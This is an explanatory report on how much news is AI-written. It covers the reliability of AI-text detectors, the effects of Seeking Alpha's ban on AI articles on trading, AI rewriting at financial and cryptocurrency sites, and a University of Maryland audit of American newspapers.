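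Researchers and companies disagree about how to label human text edited by AI. Desai and colleagues counted human text as AI if it had passed through a language model, even in a dataset where the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing exceeds a threshold, so Desai and colleagues excluded its results on edited texts from its score. Whether a reporter's story counts as AI-written after a light AI grammar check could therefore depend on the definition, even if the detector makes no mistake.

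It is also unclear how detectors classify template-based stories. Pangram's training pool included 500,000 news articles from 2021 or earlier, all labelled human. These may include some of AP's automated earnings stories, in which case Pangram was trained to classify such text as human. That label would be accurate in one sense, since people wrote the sentences in the templates. But a detector based on perplexity might flag the same stories as AI-generated because their wording is so predictable. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI tested template text separately, so a detector-based estimate of the machine-generated share may or may not include it.

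### Why one flag proves little

In the example with the second detector, it flags 90 of 1,000 articles, about 50 written by AI and 40 by people. A researcher can subtract the 40 false flags without knowing which articles they are on, and the resulting estimate of 5% is sound. An editor judging a single flagged article can't make that correction, and there is a 44% chance that a person wrote it.

A better detector makes wrong flags much rarer, but the chance that a flag is wrong still depends on how common AI writing is at the source. With the first detector and a true share of 9.4%, only about 7 flags in 900 are wrong. If the same detector checks 10,000 articles at a newspaper where 0.5% are AI-written, it correctly flags about 48 and wrongly flags about 8, so one flag in seven is wrong. Across all 186,507 articles in the newspaper audit, a false positive rate of 0.08% would produce roughly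 135 wrong flags. These would barely affect the national estimate, but each would mislabel a person's work as AI-written.

Several flags on the same writer aren't necessarily much stronger evidence than one, because something in the writer's style may set off the detector repeatedly. Earlier detectors flagged non-native English speakers too often, perhaps because these writers used simpler vocabulary. Emi and Spero report that Pangram wrongly flagged none of 91 essays from a test of English as a foreign language and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities. Those results are good, but they come from Pangram's own company and date from 2024.

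In 2026 the newsletter platform Substack began letting readers scan posts with Pangram. One writer called this "guilty until proven human", according to CJR. The objection is stronger against scanning single posts than against a national estimate, because each scan gives a verdict on one person. Emi and Spero themselves strongly discourage relying on Pangram alone to decide cases of plagiarism or academic misconduct.

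## Seeking Alpha: investment articles before and after a ban on AI writing

Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish articles about shares, banned AI writing in 2023. AI use on the site rose quickly after ChatGPT's release and fell quickly after the ban, so researchers could study the same publisher with and without AI writing. They could also see how traders responded, because most of the articles are about listed companies.

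### A site that pays by the article

Outside contributors write Seeking Alpha's analysis, and by 2021 the site had more than 17,000 of them. Hirshleifer and colleagues report that over 60 in-house editors review every submission and send it back for changes until it meets their standards, which usually takes 10 to 24 hours on weekdays. Contributors can publish under a pseudonym, but they must tell the site who they are and disclose any shares they own in the companies they cover.

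Seeking Alpha pays contributors a fixed amount for each article, plus an amount that depends on how many paying subscribers view it. The fixed fee rewards contributors for writing more articles, which a language model makes much easier.

Accounting researchers Mark Bradshaw, Chenyang Ma, Benjamin Yost and Yuan Zou ran AI detectors, including Originality.ai and GPTZero, on about 76,000 Seeking Alpha articles. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem*, the AI share rose from about 1.6% to a peak of 13.5% after ChatGPT's launch. In 2023 the site equated AI use with plagiarism and began enforcing a rule against it, and the share dropped steeply. An April 2025 draft of the study, listed in Harvard Business School's *Publications*, put the peak at 13.4%.

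Hirshleifer and colleagues, who used only GPTZero, found a similar peak of 13.7% in late 2023. In their data, the share began to fall in December 2023 and levelled off at about 3% after March 2024. Their chart marks the start of the ban as 30 November 2023, but one of their tests treats everything after 31 October as post-ban.

Their paper also gives the average AI probability of a Seeking Alpha article from December 2022 to December 2024 as 10.65%, which is easy to misread as the share of articles flagged as AI-written. That monthly share started near zero, peaked at 13.7% and ended at 3%, so its average must be lower. The average probability is higher because GPTZero gives even human-looking articles a small AI probability. The median article scored 2.75%. Judging by the number of days on which a company had at least one flagged article, GPTZero flagged only about 7% of the articles over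 the two years.

All these shares describe what the editors accepted. If they rejected AI-written drafts more often than others, the share among submissions was higher.

### Was the first 1.6% real?

The starting level is probably mostly detector error. Graphite's three detectors flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of web articles dated before ChatGPT's release, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written news in Jabarian and Imas's test. A few of the flags on Seeking Alpha could be correct, since companies were already selling writing tools based on an earlier OpenAI model in 2022. Running the same detectors on the site's articles from 2018, before such tools were on sale, would largely show how much of the starting level is error.

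If all of the 1.6% is error and the detectors missed no AI writing, the true peak was about 12.1% instead of 13.5%, a small difference. The same error rate could account for about half of the 3% that remained after the ban. But that 3% comes from Hirshleifer and colleagues, whose own series was nearly zero in November 2022, so most of it is probably real AI writing.

### Traders responded less to AI articles

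To see whether investors acted on the articles, Bradshaw and colleagues compared trading volume in the ten minutes before and after each one appeared. Volume was 15.6% higher after human articles and 8.0% higher after AI articles. AI articles also moved share prices less and drew fewer comments, and editors were less likely to choose them as Editor's Picks.

Detector errors would make this gap look smaller than it is. If people wrote one in ten of the flagged articles, and those articles drew the usual 15.6% rise, the rise for the true AI articles would be about 7.2%.

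The short window makes it unlikely that other news caused the extra trading, but AI and human articles still differed in the companies they covered. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that contributors used AI more when writing about small companies and those with few analysts or little recent news. An article about a company that few people follow might cause less trading whether or not AI wrote it.

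AI articles by contributors with at least 18 months on the platform drew significantly stronger market reactions than those by newcomers who had joined just after ChatGPT's launch. The Harvard Business School AI Institute interprets this as a sign that expertise still matters when the writer uses AI. The reactions could also be stronger because established contributors have more followers, who trade on whatever they publish.

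### Weaker articles about more companies

Contributors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't, but the increase reversed sharply after the ban. Some of the extra articles covered companies that the site had neglected, most of them small. At the height of AI use, the share of companies with coverage rose from roughly 40% to 47%. Liquidity, the ease of trading a stock without moving its price, improved by 5% to 6%, and prices reflected news faster.

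The average article can get worse while investors as a group become better informed, as a hypothetical market of 1,000 companies illustrates. Each covered company has one article. A human article carries two units of information and an AI article carries one, which is roughly the ratio of the trading responses to them.

| Situation | Human articles | AI articles | Average value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
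| No AI | 400 | 0 | 2.00 | 800 |
| AI articles cover 70 more companies | 400 | 70 | 1.85 | 870 |
| AI articles also replace 70 human ones | 330 | 140 | 1.70 | 800 |
| AI articles also replace 150 human ones | 250 | 220 | 1.53 | 720 |

The average falls in every row after the first. The total rises as long as AI mostly adds articles that nobody would otherwise have written, but falls once AI replaces too much human writing. In this market, the gain disappears when AI articles make up 30% of all articles, more than twice the real peak share.

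The example is probably a little unfair to AI, because the first article about a neglected company should be worth more than the twentieth about Apple. In *Financial analysis on social media and disclosure processing costs*, Gomez, Heflin and colleagues studied earnings announcements, when well-informed investors usually gain an edge over everyone else. That edge grew by less when Seeking Alpha had published more analysis in the preceding weeks. The difference was larger for companies with little traditional coverage, which fits the idea that contributors help most where nobody else is writing. It was also larger when the contributors were more credible, so many articles by unknown newcomers might help less.

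AP's automated earnings stories also improved liquidity but did not make prices adjust faster, perhaps because they only repeated the companies' figures. Seeking Alpha articles, by contrast, are supposed to interpret those figures.

### The same technology on WallStreetBets

Hirshleifer and colleagues compared Seeking Alpha with WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum with over 13 million subscribers, whose users favor high-risk trades. The forum grew enormously around the 2021 surge in GameStop shares. Posts appear immediately, without an editor's review, and users can stay anonymous and hold several accounts. They aren't paid, but popular posts earn them status on the forum.

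AI use there grew more slowly but did not fall. The share of AI content stayed below 2% until mid-2023 and reached about 7% in December 2024. This figure covers only messages of more than 50 words, because detectors struggle with shorter ones. Only about 8.5% of the messages collected were that long, so if nobody used AI for the shorter ones, the December 2024 share would be about 0.6% of all messages. Users were more likely to use AI for opening posts than for replies. The average AI probability was 12.5% for opening posts and 3.6% for all messages in the sample.

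People on the two sites seem to use AI for different reasons. On Seeking Alpha, the AI probability was 22% higher when a contributor wrote about a company for the first time in six months. The difference shrank to about 5% when the researchers compared articles by the same person, so it is mostly explained by contributors who often move between companies using AI more in general.

On WallStreetBets, writing about an unfamiliar company made no difference to the AI probability. The probability was 44% to 55% higher when the share had just ranked in the top tenth for net buying by small investors. In a 2026 version of the paper, Hirshleifer and colleagues describe AI-assisted writing on Seeking Alpha as leaning towards analysis and credibility, and link AI-assisted writing on WallStreetBets with emotion.

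On Seeking Alpha, commenters disagreed about 10% less under AI articles than under human ones, judging by how much the tone of their comments varied. On WallStreetBets, disagreement didn't differ, but the tone of comments followed the tone of the post more closely when AI had written it. The measure of this link was 0.08 for human posts and 0.17 for AI posts.

### Spreads, volatility and lottery-like jumps

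The researchers then examined what happened to a company's shares in the five trading days after an AI-written article or post.

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept. It is a cost of trading, and dealers widen it when they fear the other side knows more than they do. Hirshleifer and colleagues used the effective spread, which is based on actual trade prices. Volatility is how widely a share's daily returns vary. The researchers measured abnormal volume against the share's own volume a few weeks earlier.

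A lottery-like jump is a day on which a share has its best return in 21 trading days and that return ranks in the top tenth of all shares. These jumps attract people who buy shares like lottery tickets, and earlier research links the jumps with overpricing.

| Over the next five trading days | After AI articles on Seeking Alpha | After AI posts on WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| Effective bid-ask spread | 5.3% narrower | No clear change |
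| Abnormal volume | No clear change | About 5% higher |
| Volatility | No clear change | About 10% higher |
| Odds of the best day in 21 | No clear change | 18% higher |
| Odds of a lottery-like jump | 28.5% lower | 44% higher |

The average spread for shares covered on Seeking Alpha was 0.41% of the price, so a 5.3% reduction is small. On a $10 share, it would narrow the spread from 4.1 cents to about 3.9. Spreads also narrowed after human-written articles, but by about half as much.

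Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a share had a 5% chance of a lottery-like jump, a 44% increase in the odds would raise that chance to about 7%. Human posts on WallStreetBets had no clear link with jumps. On Seeking Alpha, the odds of a jump were lower after human articles too, by 30.6%, so AI doesn't explain why jumps were less likely there. The results for volatility on WallStreetBets and for jumps after AI articles on Seeking Alpha are statistically weak.

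### What the 35 basis points measure

The paper claims that the tone of AI articles on Seeking Alpha predicts share prices. The researchers scored each article's tone by counting positive and negative words, and calculated the share's abnormal return, which is its return minus the market's, over the five trading days after publication. A more positive tone predicted a return 0.35 percentage points higher for AI articles than for human ones, or $35 on a $10,000 holding.

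The 35-basis-point figure compares how well tone predicts returns in AI and human articles. It is not what investors earned by buying after upbeat AI articles. For human articles, a more positive tone was followed by slightly lower returns. The paper's estimates imply the following returns, measured relative to a human article of average tone. "Positive" means one standard deviation above average, which is clearly upbeat but not extreme.

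| Article | Tone | Abnormal return over the next week, compared with a human article of average tone |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Average | 0 basis points |
| Human | Positive | −15 |
| AI | Average | −33 |
| AI | Positive | −13 |

Moving from an average to a positive tone adds 20 basis points to the expected return after AI articles and subtracts 15 after human ones, a difference of 35. But even after a positive AI article, the expected return is slightly worse than after a human article of average tone. The −33 is an uncertain estimate, so this ranking could be wrong, though it is still a good reason not to treat the 35 basis points as a trading profit.

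The tone of AI articles seems to carry some information, because the share price did not move back over the following week, which it usually would after misplaced enthusiasm. Small investors' trades also predicted returns better on days when Seeking Alpha carried an AI article about the company. A typical increase in their net buying on those days predicted a return over the next week that was 43 basis points higher than the same increase predicted on other days. Both results only just pass the usual test of statistical significance, and the paper runs many such tests. On WallStreetBets, there was no clear sign that AI posts predicted returns or made small investors' trades more informative.

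### Two meanings of "informative"

Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that AI articles are less informative than human ones, while Hirshleifer and colleagues found that AI articles had a more useful tone. Both teams studied Seeking Alpha over much the same period and agree on several facts, including that AI articles get fewer comments. They differ mainly in what they count as information.

Suppose an article contains a correct estimate that Harrow Tools is worth 1% more than its current price. If readers trust the article and buy within ten minutes, the price rises by 1%, leaving no later rise for the article to predict. If readers ignore it, the price hardly moves that morning but may drift up by 1% over the week as others reach the same conclusion. The article looks informative in Bradshaw and colleagues' test and useless in Hirshleifer and colleagues' if readers trust it, and the reverse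 if they ignore it. Both teams could therefore be right if AI articles contain useful information that readers are slow to act on.

Readers of Seeking Alpha do seem to overlook useful articles. *Influence and Predictive Value of Seeking Alpha Articles* (2024) found that articles with features of detailed analysis gave better medium- and long-term advice but drew a weaker immediate reaction. Readers seemed to pick articles by superficial features instead of reading them in full. Depth is unlikely to explain the results for the AI articles, though, since they contained fewer numbers and images than human ones. A better explanation may be that the AI articles more often covered small companies, whose share prices tend to react slowly to news.

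Some of AI's 35-point advantage also comes from the poor record of human contributors in those two years. Earlier research had found that a more positive tone in Seeking Alpha articles predicted higher returns, but in Hirshleifer and colleagues' sample, a more positive tone in human articles predicted lower returns.

The weak immediate response looks like the more reliable of the two findings. It doesn't depend on scoring an article's tone with a word list, and the comments and editors' choices are consistent with it. But it reflects how readers and editors judged the articles, which may differ from how accurate the articles were.

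### What the ban can prove

Prolific contributors may have been keener to try AI, which could explain the 33.1% difference in output even if AI had little effect. The ban helps test this because Seeking Alpha imposed it on everyone at once, for reasons unrelated to any one contributor or company. When AI users' extra output disappears after the ban, the most likely explanation is that AI had made it possible. The same reasoning applies to coverage and liquidity if they change most for the companies that AI users had been covering.

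Coverage may have fallen for reasons other than contributors writing more slowly without AI. Some contributors may have left the site in protest, or editors may have become slower and stricter with everyone.

Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 allows a tighter comparison because it affected analysts in Italy but not those abroad. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared the two groups' work on the same companies. During the ban, Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign ones. News about a company should have affected both groups, so the difference supports the view that AI raises analysts' output.

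We can learn much less from the ban about the quality of individual articles, because the 15.6% and 8.0% figures come from articles that different people chose to write about different companies, and banning AI doesn't remove those differences.

Hirshleifer and colleagues' market results are also correlations, and the researchers mostly describe them that way. They compare each share with itself on other days, which removes lasting differences between companies but not temporary ones. This is a serious problem on WallStreetBets, where AI posts tend to follow a rush of buying that could cause both the posts and the later jumps. The researchers adjusted for the number of posts and for the share's returns and volatility over the previous month, but not for the rush itself in their estimates for volatility and jumps.

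The researchers used the ban to check their results on when contributors used AI and how readers commented. Before the ban, the AI probability was 4.2 percentage points higher for first-time coverage of a company. Afterwards, the difference was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the other patterns also weakened, perhaps because too few AI articles were left to measure. The researchers did not repeat this check for their results on returns and spreads.

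### Less AI, or better hidden?

A rule against AI writing also gives contributors a reason to hide it. They could reword the output until a detector no longer flagged it, and the measured share of AI writing would fall even if they used AI as much as before.

This could explain part of the fall but probably not most of it. If the true share had stayed at 13.7%, GPTZero would have had to miss 78% of the AI articles to flag only 3% of all articles. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI texts in most categories after a commercial tool had reworded them. If every remaining AI user had used such a tool and GPTZero missed half their articles, the true share after the ban would be about 6%, less than half the peak.

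Output is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a detector in the same way. Contributors who secretly kept using AI would have kept most of the speed it gave them, but the extra output of AI users disappeared. AI use on WallStreetBets kept rising through 2024, so the fall on Seeking Alpha was not part of a general loss of interest in AI writing. Seeking Alpha also knows who its contributors are and pays them, so it can enforce a rule in a way that an anonymous forum can't.

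Some AI writing may still have got past the editors. In February 2024, after the ban, the site published an article on Nike that GPTZero rated 98% likely to be entirely AI-written. A single flag is weak evidence that a particular writer used AI, but it would be surprising if the flags were wrong for all of the remaining 3% of articles.

Detectors cannot show whether contributors changed how they use AI. Someone who once posted a model's draft may now write the article themselves after asking the model to summarise a company's accounts. The published wording would be human, and the article would count as human-written under most definitions.

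Seeking Alpha still offers machine-written analysis. Around May 2025 it added a feature called "Analyze with AI", which writes up-to-date reports on companies for premium subscribers. A count of contributors' articles does not include these reports.

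## Business and cryptocurrency news sites that publish AI-written articles

While Seeking Alpha's editors tried to keep AI drafts off the site, other financial publishers published AI-written articles under their own names. One of the largest was Investing.com, a market-data and news site based in Tel Aviv. In late 2023 the news outlet Semafor reported that Investing.com's AI-written stories often looked like thinly disguised copies of articles competitors had published an hour or more earlier.

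### Investing.com and its competitors' stories

In early November 2023, the blog CryptoNewsLand posted a four-paragraph item about a recovery in the cryptocurrency XRP. A few hours later, Investing.com published its own four-paragraph item on the recovery, which contained nine of the same statistics and cited the same dataset. That day Investing.com also compared Microsoft's shares with Google's, making the same points about each company as a Motley Fool article published an hour earlier. In October, its story on a legal victory for Grayscale Investments had cited the same sources as an earlier FXStreet story: a YouTuber, an account on X and analysts at Berenberg.

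Some overlap is normal when two sites cover the same event, and nine statistics could come from one public dataset. The Grayscale story is harder to explain by chance, because two people working separately would rarely choose the same set of commentators. Semafor thought Investing.com was probably feeding other sites' articles to a language model and publishing the reworded result, but it had no direct evidence. Investing.com did not answer Semafor's questions, and an administrator confirmed only that the company had received them.

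Each story carried a notice that AI had helped write it and that an editor had overseen the work. None credited or linked to the competitor, so readers could not tell who had found the facts.

FXStreet has 60 people following the currency markets, and its head of content told Semafor that AI rewrites were eroding the site's advantage. The Motley Fool's chief legal officer was less worried, joking that AI now "copies good content and makes it mediocre". Semafor judged some of the AI versions more concise than the originals. Copyright generally protects wording, not facts, so a thorough rewrite may be lawful even when it takes readers from the site that reported the story.

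### Fifty-two articles in a day

Quartz, an established business news site, published at least 52 articles under one byline on 8 October 2026, according to *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026). Waugh put the output at around 20,000 words a day, or just under 400 words an article. That is about one article every nine minutes over an eight-hour day. AP's business reporters together used to write about 300 earnings stories a quarter. At 52 articles a day, Quartz would publish more than that under this byline in six working days.

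That speed is the best evidence of heavy AI use, because hardly anyone could write 52 articles in a day on subjects that include dog breeds, drug research, share prices and cybersecurity. A tool called Made By Humans also rated one Quartz feature as 100% AI-written, though that result would mean little on its own. Someone may check the drafts before they appear, but at nine minutes per article they would have little time to do so.

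Waugh found that this byline accounts for nearly all of the website's daily reporting, most of it rewritten from other sources. The Canadian software company Redbrick bought Quartz in 2025 and planned to combine it with Paved, its platform for making money from newsletters. Quartz's newsletters appear to contain original journalism, and it recently launched a six-part investigative podcast, unlike sites whose new owners buy a familiar name only to fill it with AI text. The AI share of Quartz could be close to 100% or fairly low, depending on whether someone counts the website or the newsletters.

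### An openly automated byline

The cryptocurrency site Decrypt discloses AI authorship in the byline. *Crypto news sites using AI to produce content* (Roush, 2026) quotes a November 2026 report by the trade publication Press Gazette, which drew on the work of Andrey Sergeenkov, an independent cryptocurrency researcher. An author called "Decrypt Agent" first appeared on the site in March 2026 and had written 625 articles by 20 October, or about three a day. The Quartz byline produces far more. As with AP's earnings stories, anyone can count these articles without a detector.

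Decrypt laid off several writers in July, four months after the automated byline appeared. Press Gazette interprets this as Decrypt, like at least one other site, bringing in AI reporters to replace staff, and the order of events fits. But the trade was shrinking, and other sites were laying people off too. CoinTelegraph let several employees go, and Press Gazette understood that Blockworks, Bankless, Unchained and others had also cut jobs, though it did not link those cuts to AI. Decrypt might have had to lay off writers anyway and used software to maintain its output. Press Gazette also reports that CoinDesk and The Defiant, two other cryptocurrency sites, rely on AI-written articles.

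### Chainstory's 48%

The most widely quoted figure for business and cryptocurrency news sites comes from Chainstory, a public relations firm that examined 80,000 articles five sites published between January and June 2025. According to crypto.news' *Chainstory*, 48% of the articles carried a notice disclosing some use of AI.

Chainstory chose the five sites because they had explicit policies on disclosing AI use, a criterion that excluded sites that ban AI and sites that use it without saying so. The firm acknowledged that the real figure might be higher or lower, both for these sites and for cryptocurrency news in general.

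The sites also differ enormously. Roush (2025), in *Nearly half of crypto stories written by AI*, lists the share for each one, and the simple average of the five is only 29%. The overall figure can be as high as 48% only if the sites with the highest shares also published most of the articles. Suppose a fraction *x* of the articles came from Investing.com and The Defiant. Neither had a share above 54.8%, and none of the other three had a share above 18.3%, so the overall share can't exceed

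> 54.8% × *x* + 18.3% × (1 − *x*)

For this to reach 48%, *x* must be at least 0.81, so two sites supplied at least four-fifths of the sample. Most of that probably came from Investing.com, the much larger publisher. The article counts below are invented, but they fit the published shares.

| Site | Share with AI, as published | Articles (invented) | AI articles that would result |
|---|---|---|---|
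| Investing.com | 54.8% | 64,000 | 35,072 |
| The Defiant | 48.8% | 2,000 | 976 |
| Benzinga | 18.3% | 6,000 | 1,098 |
| CoinDesk | 13.4% | 5,000 | 670 |
| Bitcoin News | 9.6% | 3,000 | 288 |
| All five | 48% | 80,000 | 38,104 |

With these counts, excluding Investing.com would lower the result from 48% to 19%, so the "nearly half of crypto news" figure may largely reflect one company's articles.

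The claim also became stronger as people repeated it. The articles disclosed some use of AI, which could mean anything from a little help to a full draft, but according to Roush's headline, AI writes nearly half of the stories. Chainstory encouraged this interpretation by describing the articles on Investing.com as attributed to machine authorship. Its co-chief executive was more careful, saying that everyone in crypto journalism now uses AI in some way but that it hasn't replaced human reporting.

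As a public relations firm, Chainstory benefits from a striking number, and it is good at getting its research noticed. Semafor's *Crypto news sites take down posts critical of crypto PR* describes fairly wide coverage of another Chainstory study, on cryptocurrency press releases. Investing.com and Crypto Potato each published an article about that study and later removed it, and neither told Semafor why. Still, the count of AI notices is easy to redo because the notices are public, and I see no sign that Chainstory got the arithmetic wrong.

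Its most useful finding may be that the share rose at all five sites between January and June 2025. The way Chainstory picked the sites can't easily explain a rise within each of them, but more thorough labelling could.

### Why a count of notices can be too high or too low

Counting AI-use notices overstates the number of machine-generated articles if many of the notices cover light use. For example, Futurism's *Who asked for this?* describes how *The Wall Street Journal* tested AI-generated summaries in a "Key Points" box above the article. Readers see the notice that an AI tool wrote the summary only if they click an icon in the corner of the box. The notice doesn't apply to the article itself, but a program that searches the page for the words "artificial intelligence tool" could count the whole article as AI-written.

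The count is too low if publishers leave AI text unlabelled. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, describes AI-generated work appearing under the name of a journalist Clickout had dismissed. The company specialises in "parasite SEO", placing content on a site with an established reputation with search engines so that the content ranks higher. Anyone counting bylines or AI notices would record such an article as human-written. Notices can also disappear when another site republishes a story, as AP found with its earnings stories.

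Both errors fit into one line of arithmetic:

> machine-generated share = labelled share × portion of labelled articles that are mostly machine-written + unlabelled share × portion of unlabelled articles that are mostly machine-written

Chainstory's count gives only the share of articles that were labelled, 48%. If half of the labelled articles and 5% of the remaining 52% were mostly machine-written, the machine-written share on these sites would be 24% + 2.6%, or about 27%. If the portions were 95% and 20%, it would be 45.6% + 10.4%, or 56%. Researchers could narrow this range by running a good detector on a random sample of each group.

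### AI drafts with an editor

*Fortune*, the American business magazine, is the clearest example of a publisher that reports gains from AI drafts while keeping people in charge of them. In mid-2025 it told staff that a former editor was returning to "test ways to use AI to deliver breaking news faster", according to a memo in Semafor's *Fortune and Axios warm to AI* (2025). The stories went into a new section, Fortune Intelligence, where the magazine tells readers that AI helps with the initial draft and that senior business editors verify the information before publication.

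Roush (2026), in *This Fortune journalist is cranking out content using AI*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* profile of the journalist who writes most of *Fortune*'s AI-assisted stories. When news breaks, the journalist often uploads a press release or an analyst's note to an AI tool, asks for an article, edits it and publishes it quickly. The journalist produced more stories this way in six months than any *Fortune* colleague had delivered in a year. AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20% of the magazine's web traffic in the second half of 2025.

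This rare measure of exposure shows that AI-assisted articles can find a large readership on a well-known site, but it doesn't show that they increased *Fortune*'s readership by 20%. If half of the visits to those articles would otherwise have gone to other *Fortune* stories, the site would have had 90 visits without AI for every 100 it received, so the gain would be about 11%.

Whatever it gained, Fortune still cut 10% of its staff, or around 36 of its about 360 full-time employees. TheWrap's *Fortune Cuts 10% of Staff* reports that the magazine's chief executive blamed the layoffs on falling web traffic and the "onset of AI".

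The Defiant, second in Chainstory's ranking, says that automating routine updates with the AI news service DeepNewz let its editors concentrate on long features and reduced the cost of producing content. AP made the same argument for automating earnings stories, but backed it with an estimate of the time saved. The editor of crypto.news, however, told Chainstory that AI is very good at summarising long reports and finding statistics, but that the articles it writes are poor and often sound robotic.

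None of these publishers has shown that edited AI drafts are as accurate as reporters' own work. That would take a comparison of errors, ideally by someone outside the company who doesn't know which articles began as AI drafts.

### AI summaries of articles by reporters

A financial publisher can also have reporters write the article and use a language model only for the summary. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Media*, by Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp, examines this practice at *The Wall Street Journal*. According to LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries*, the study used 1,734 articles about 158 companies, published between July 2024 and June 2025. About a third of the articles, nearly 600, had an AI summary.

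The researchers compared how the companies' shares traded after articles with and without a summary. Ethier (2026), in *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim*, reports that trading volume was higher and the market reaction stronger when the article had a summary. This comparison alone doesn't establish that the summaries caused the difference, because the newspaper may have tended to put them on its more important stories, which would have moved the market more anyway.

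The experiment avoids that problem. The researchers randomly assigned business school graduate students to read news articles with or without an AI summary and then tested what they remembered. The summaries seemed to improve comprehension and recall of the full article, although many people expect them to encourage skimming, with readers taking in little beyond the bullet points. The summaries also drew attention to the information they highlighted.

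Together, the two parts make it more likely that the summaries caused some of the extra trading. But the students in the experiment were given an article to read, while subscribers can stop after the "Key Points" box, so the summaries could improve students' recall and still lead subscribers to skim more.

The weaker trading after AI-written articles on Seeking Alpha doesn't contradict this, because the *Journal*'s summaries summarized a reporter's work in a newspaper that investors already trusted. The summaries seem more like AP's earnings stories, which also made existing information easier to take in.

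The extra attention makes the choice of bullet points important. If an AI summary left out the main news, as AP's automated story on Under Armour did, readers could still find that news in the reporter's article below but might give it less weight. Cho and colleagues call the summaries "interpretive cues" for similar reasons. A detector run on the body of such an article should label it human-written, and a count of machine-written articles would leave it out, even though software had influenced what readers took from it.

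### No estimate for financial news as a whole

There appears to be no representative estimate of how much financial news is machine-generated. The available figures cover AP's earnings stories, contributors' articles on Seeking Alpha, and five sites that Chainstory picked for their disclosure policies. Averaging them would not produce a representative estimate, because researchers and journalists chose these publishers largely for their known use of AI or their policies on it.

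To estimate the share properly, researchers would first need a list of financial publishers from which to draw a random sample, including news agencies, newspapers, specialist sites and the services that supply traders' terminals. Much of what these publishers produce is behind expensive subscriptions. Researchers would also have to decide whether a one-line alert counts as an article. Suppose that on one day publishers put out 5,000 automated alerts and 1,000 longer articles, and software wrote 100 of the longer articles. The machine-generated share would be 85% if alerts count as articles and 10% if they don't.

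The audit of American newspapers by Russell and colleagues comes closest to a broad sample, but it covers news of every kind. About 10.5% of its articles, nearly 20,000, are on the economy, business and finance. That is enough for a good estimate of the AI share of newspapers' business coverage, but the estimate would leave out most of what investors read elsewhere, including Investing.com, Decrypt and financial terminals.

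## American newspapers: the University of Maryland audit

The 9% estimate for American newspapers comes from a team led by Jenna Russell, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. The team posted the paper in October 2025, revised it twice that November and published it in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Besides counting AI articles, the team checked facts, looked for disclosures and examined the opinion pages of three national newspapers.

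### Collecting the articles

The researchers started from an online directory of American newspapers. Roughly twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025, their program read each paper's RSS feed and downloaded up to 50 of its newest articles. For some papers, including *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, they used the ProQuest newspaper archive instead. The resulting dataset contained 186,507 articles from 1,528 papers.

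Pangram then labelled each article human-written, mixed or AI-generated. Russell and colleagues count both mixed and AI-generated articles as "AI use". A small language model sorted the articles by topic, and its labels matched those of human checkers 77% of the time. The researchers took print circulation figures from a database that covers only about half of the papers and best describes the industry as it was in 2019.

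The collection averages about 122 articles per paper over three months, or nine a week. A weekly paper might publish little more than that, but a daily publishes far more, so the feeds probably carried only part of the larger papers' output.

### Where AI use is concentrated

| Group of articles | Share with AI use |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| Papers with circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
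| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| Boone Newsmedia | 20.9% |
| Advance Publications | 13.4% |
| Lee Enterprises, Adams Publishing Group, Digital First and Nash Holdings | under 2% each |

The contrast between large and small papers is weaker than it looks. When each newspaper's rate is given equal weight, the average is 5.0% for large papers and 8.5% for small ones. The comparison included only 24 large papers, one of which used AI in about a quarter of its articles. The median small paper had a rate of just 2.9%, but a minority of heavy users raised the average, so a reader of a small local paper may see very little AI writing or a great deal. The difference between large and small papers was significant in one statistical test but not in another that is less sensitive to extreme papers.

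Ownership seems to matter more. Boone operates newspapers and other publications in 91 communities in the southeast, according to Fast Company (2025), and uses AI across many subjects. Pangram found AI use in 58.3% of Boone's science and technology articles. Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, gives 58.3% as the rate for all Boone stories, almost three times the correct figure. Advance uses AI most for weather, at a rate of 74.4%. Adams uses little AI overall, but its rate for obituaries is 27.4%. Families often write obituaries, so some of the AI text may come from them.

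Non-English articles make up about 5% of the collection but about a sixth of the articles with AI use. About 80% of them are in Spanish, mostly from American papers that serve bilingual readers. Papers may be using language models to translate English articles, and Pangram could be flagging the translation. But in the researchers' test, Pangram flagged only four of 100 human-written articles after they were translated into Spanish. That is too few to account for the 31% rate of AI use among non-English articles, though other translation software might produce more such errors.

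### Weather and business coverage

Weather had the highest figure of any topic, 27.7%, followed by science and technology at 16.1% and health at 11.7%. The figure was 5.2% for crime and law and 4.3% for war. Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* describes these figures as average AI likelihoods, which differ slightly from shares of articles. If Pangram scored two of ten weather stories at 100%, a third at 77% and the rest at zero, the average likelihood would be 27.7%, but three of the ten stories would contain AI text.

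Weather stories suit automation for the same reason earnings stories do, but they make up less than 1% of the articles, so they contribute only about 0.2 percentage points to the national 9.1%.

Russell and colleagues don't state a figure for economy, business and finance in their text. They single out weather, science and health as the topics with high AI use, so the business figure is probably below the 11.7% for health. The six topics with stated figures cover only about 18% of the articles. The average across all the other topics is between about 5% and 9%, depending on how Pangram scored mixed articles. Business is one of the largest of these other topics, so its figure is unlikely to be very different from that average, but this is only a rough estimate.

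### AI text that arrives from outside

Pangram labels the published text, so its label doesn't show who used AI. A reporter can write an article without AI and still quote a statement that a press officer generated with it. The researchers found a likely case in the *Calexico Chronicle*, where Pangram labelled an article human-written but flagged a quotation in it about a grant for school grounds.

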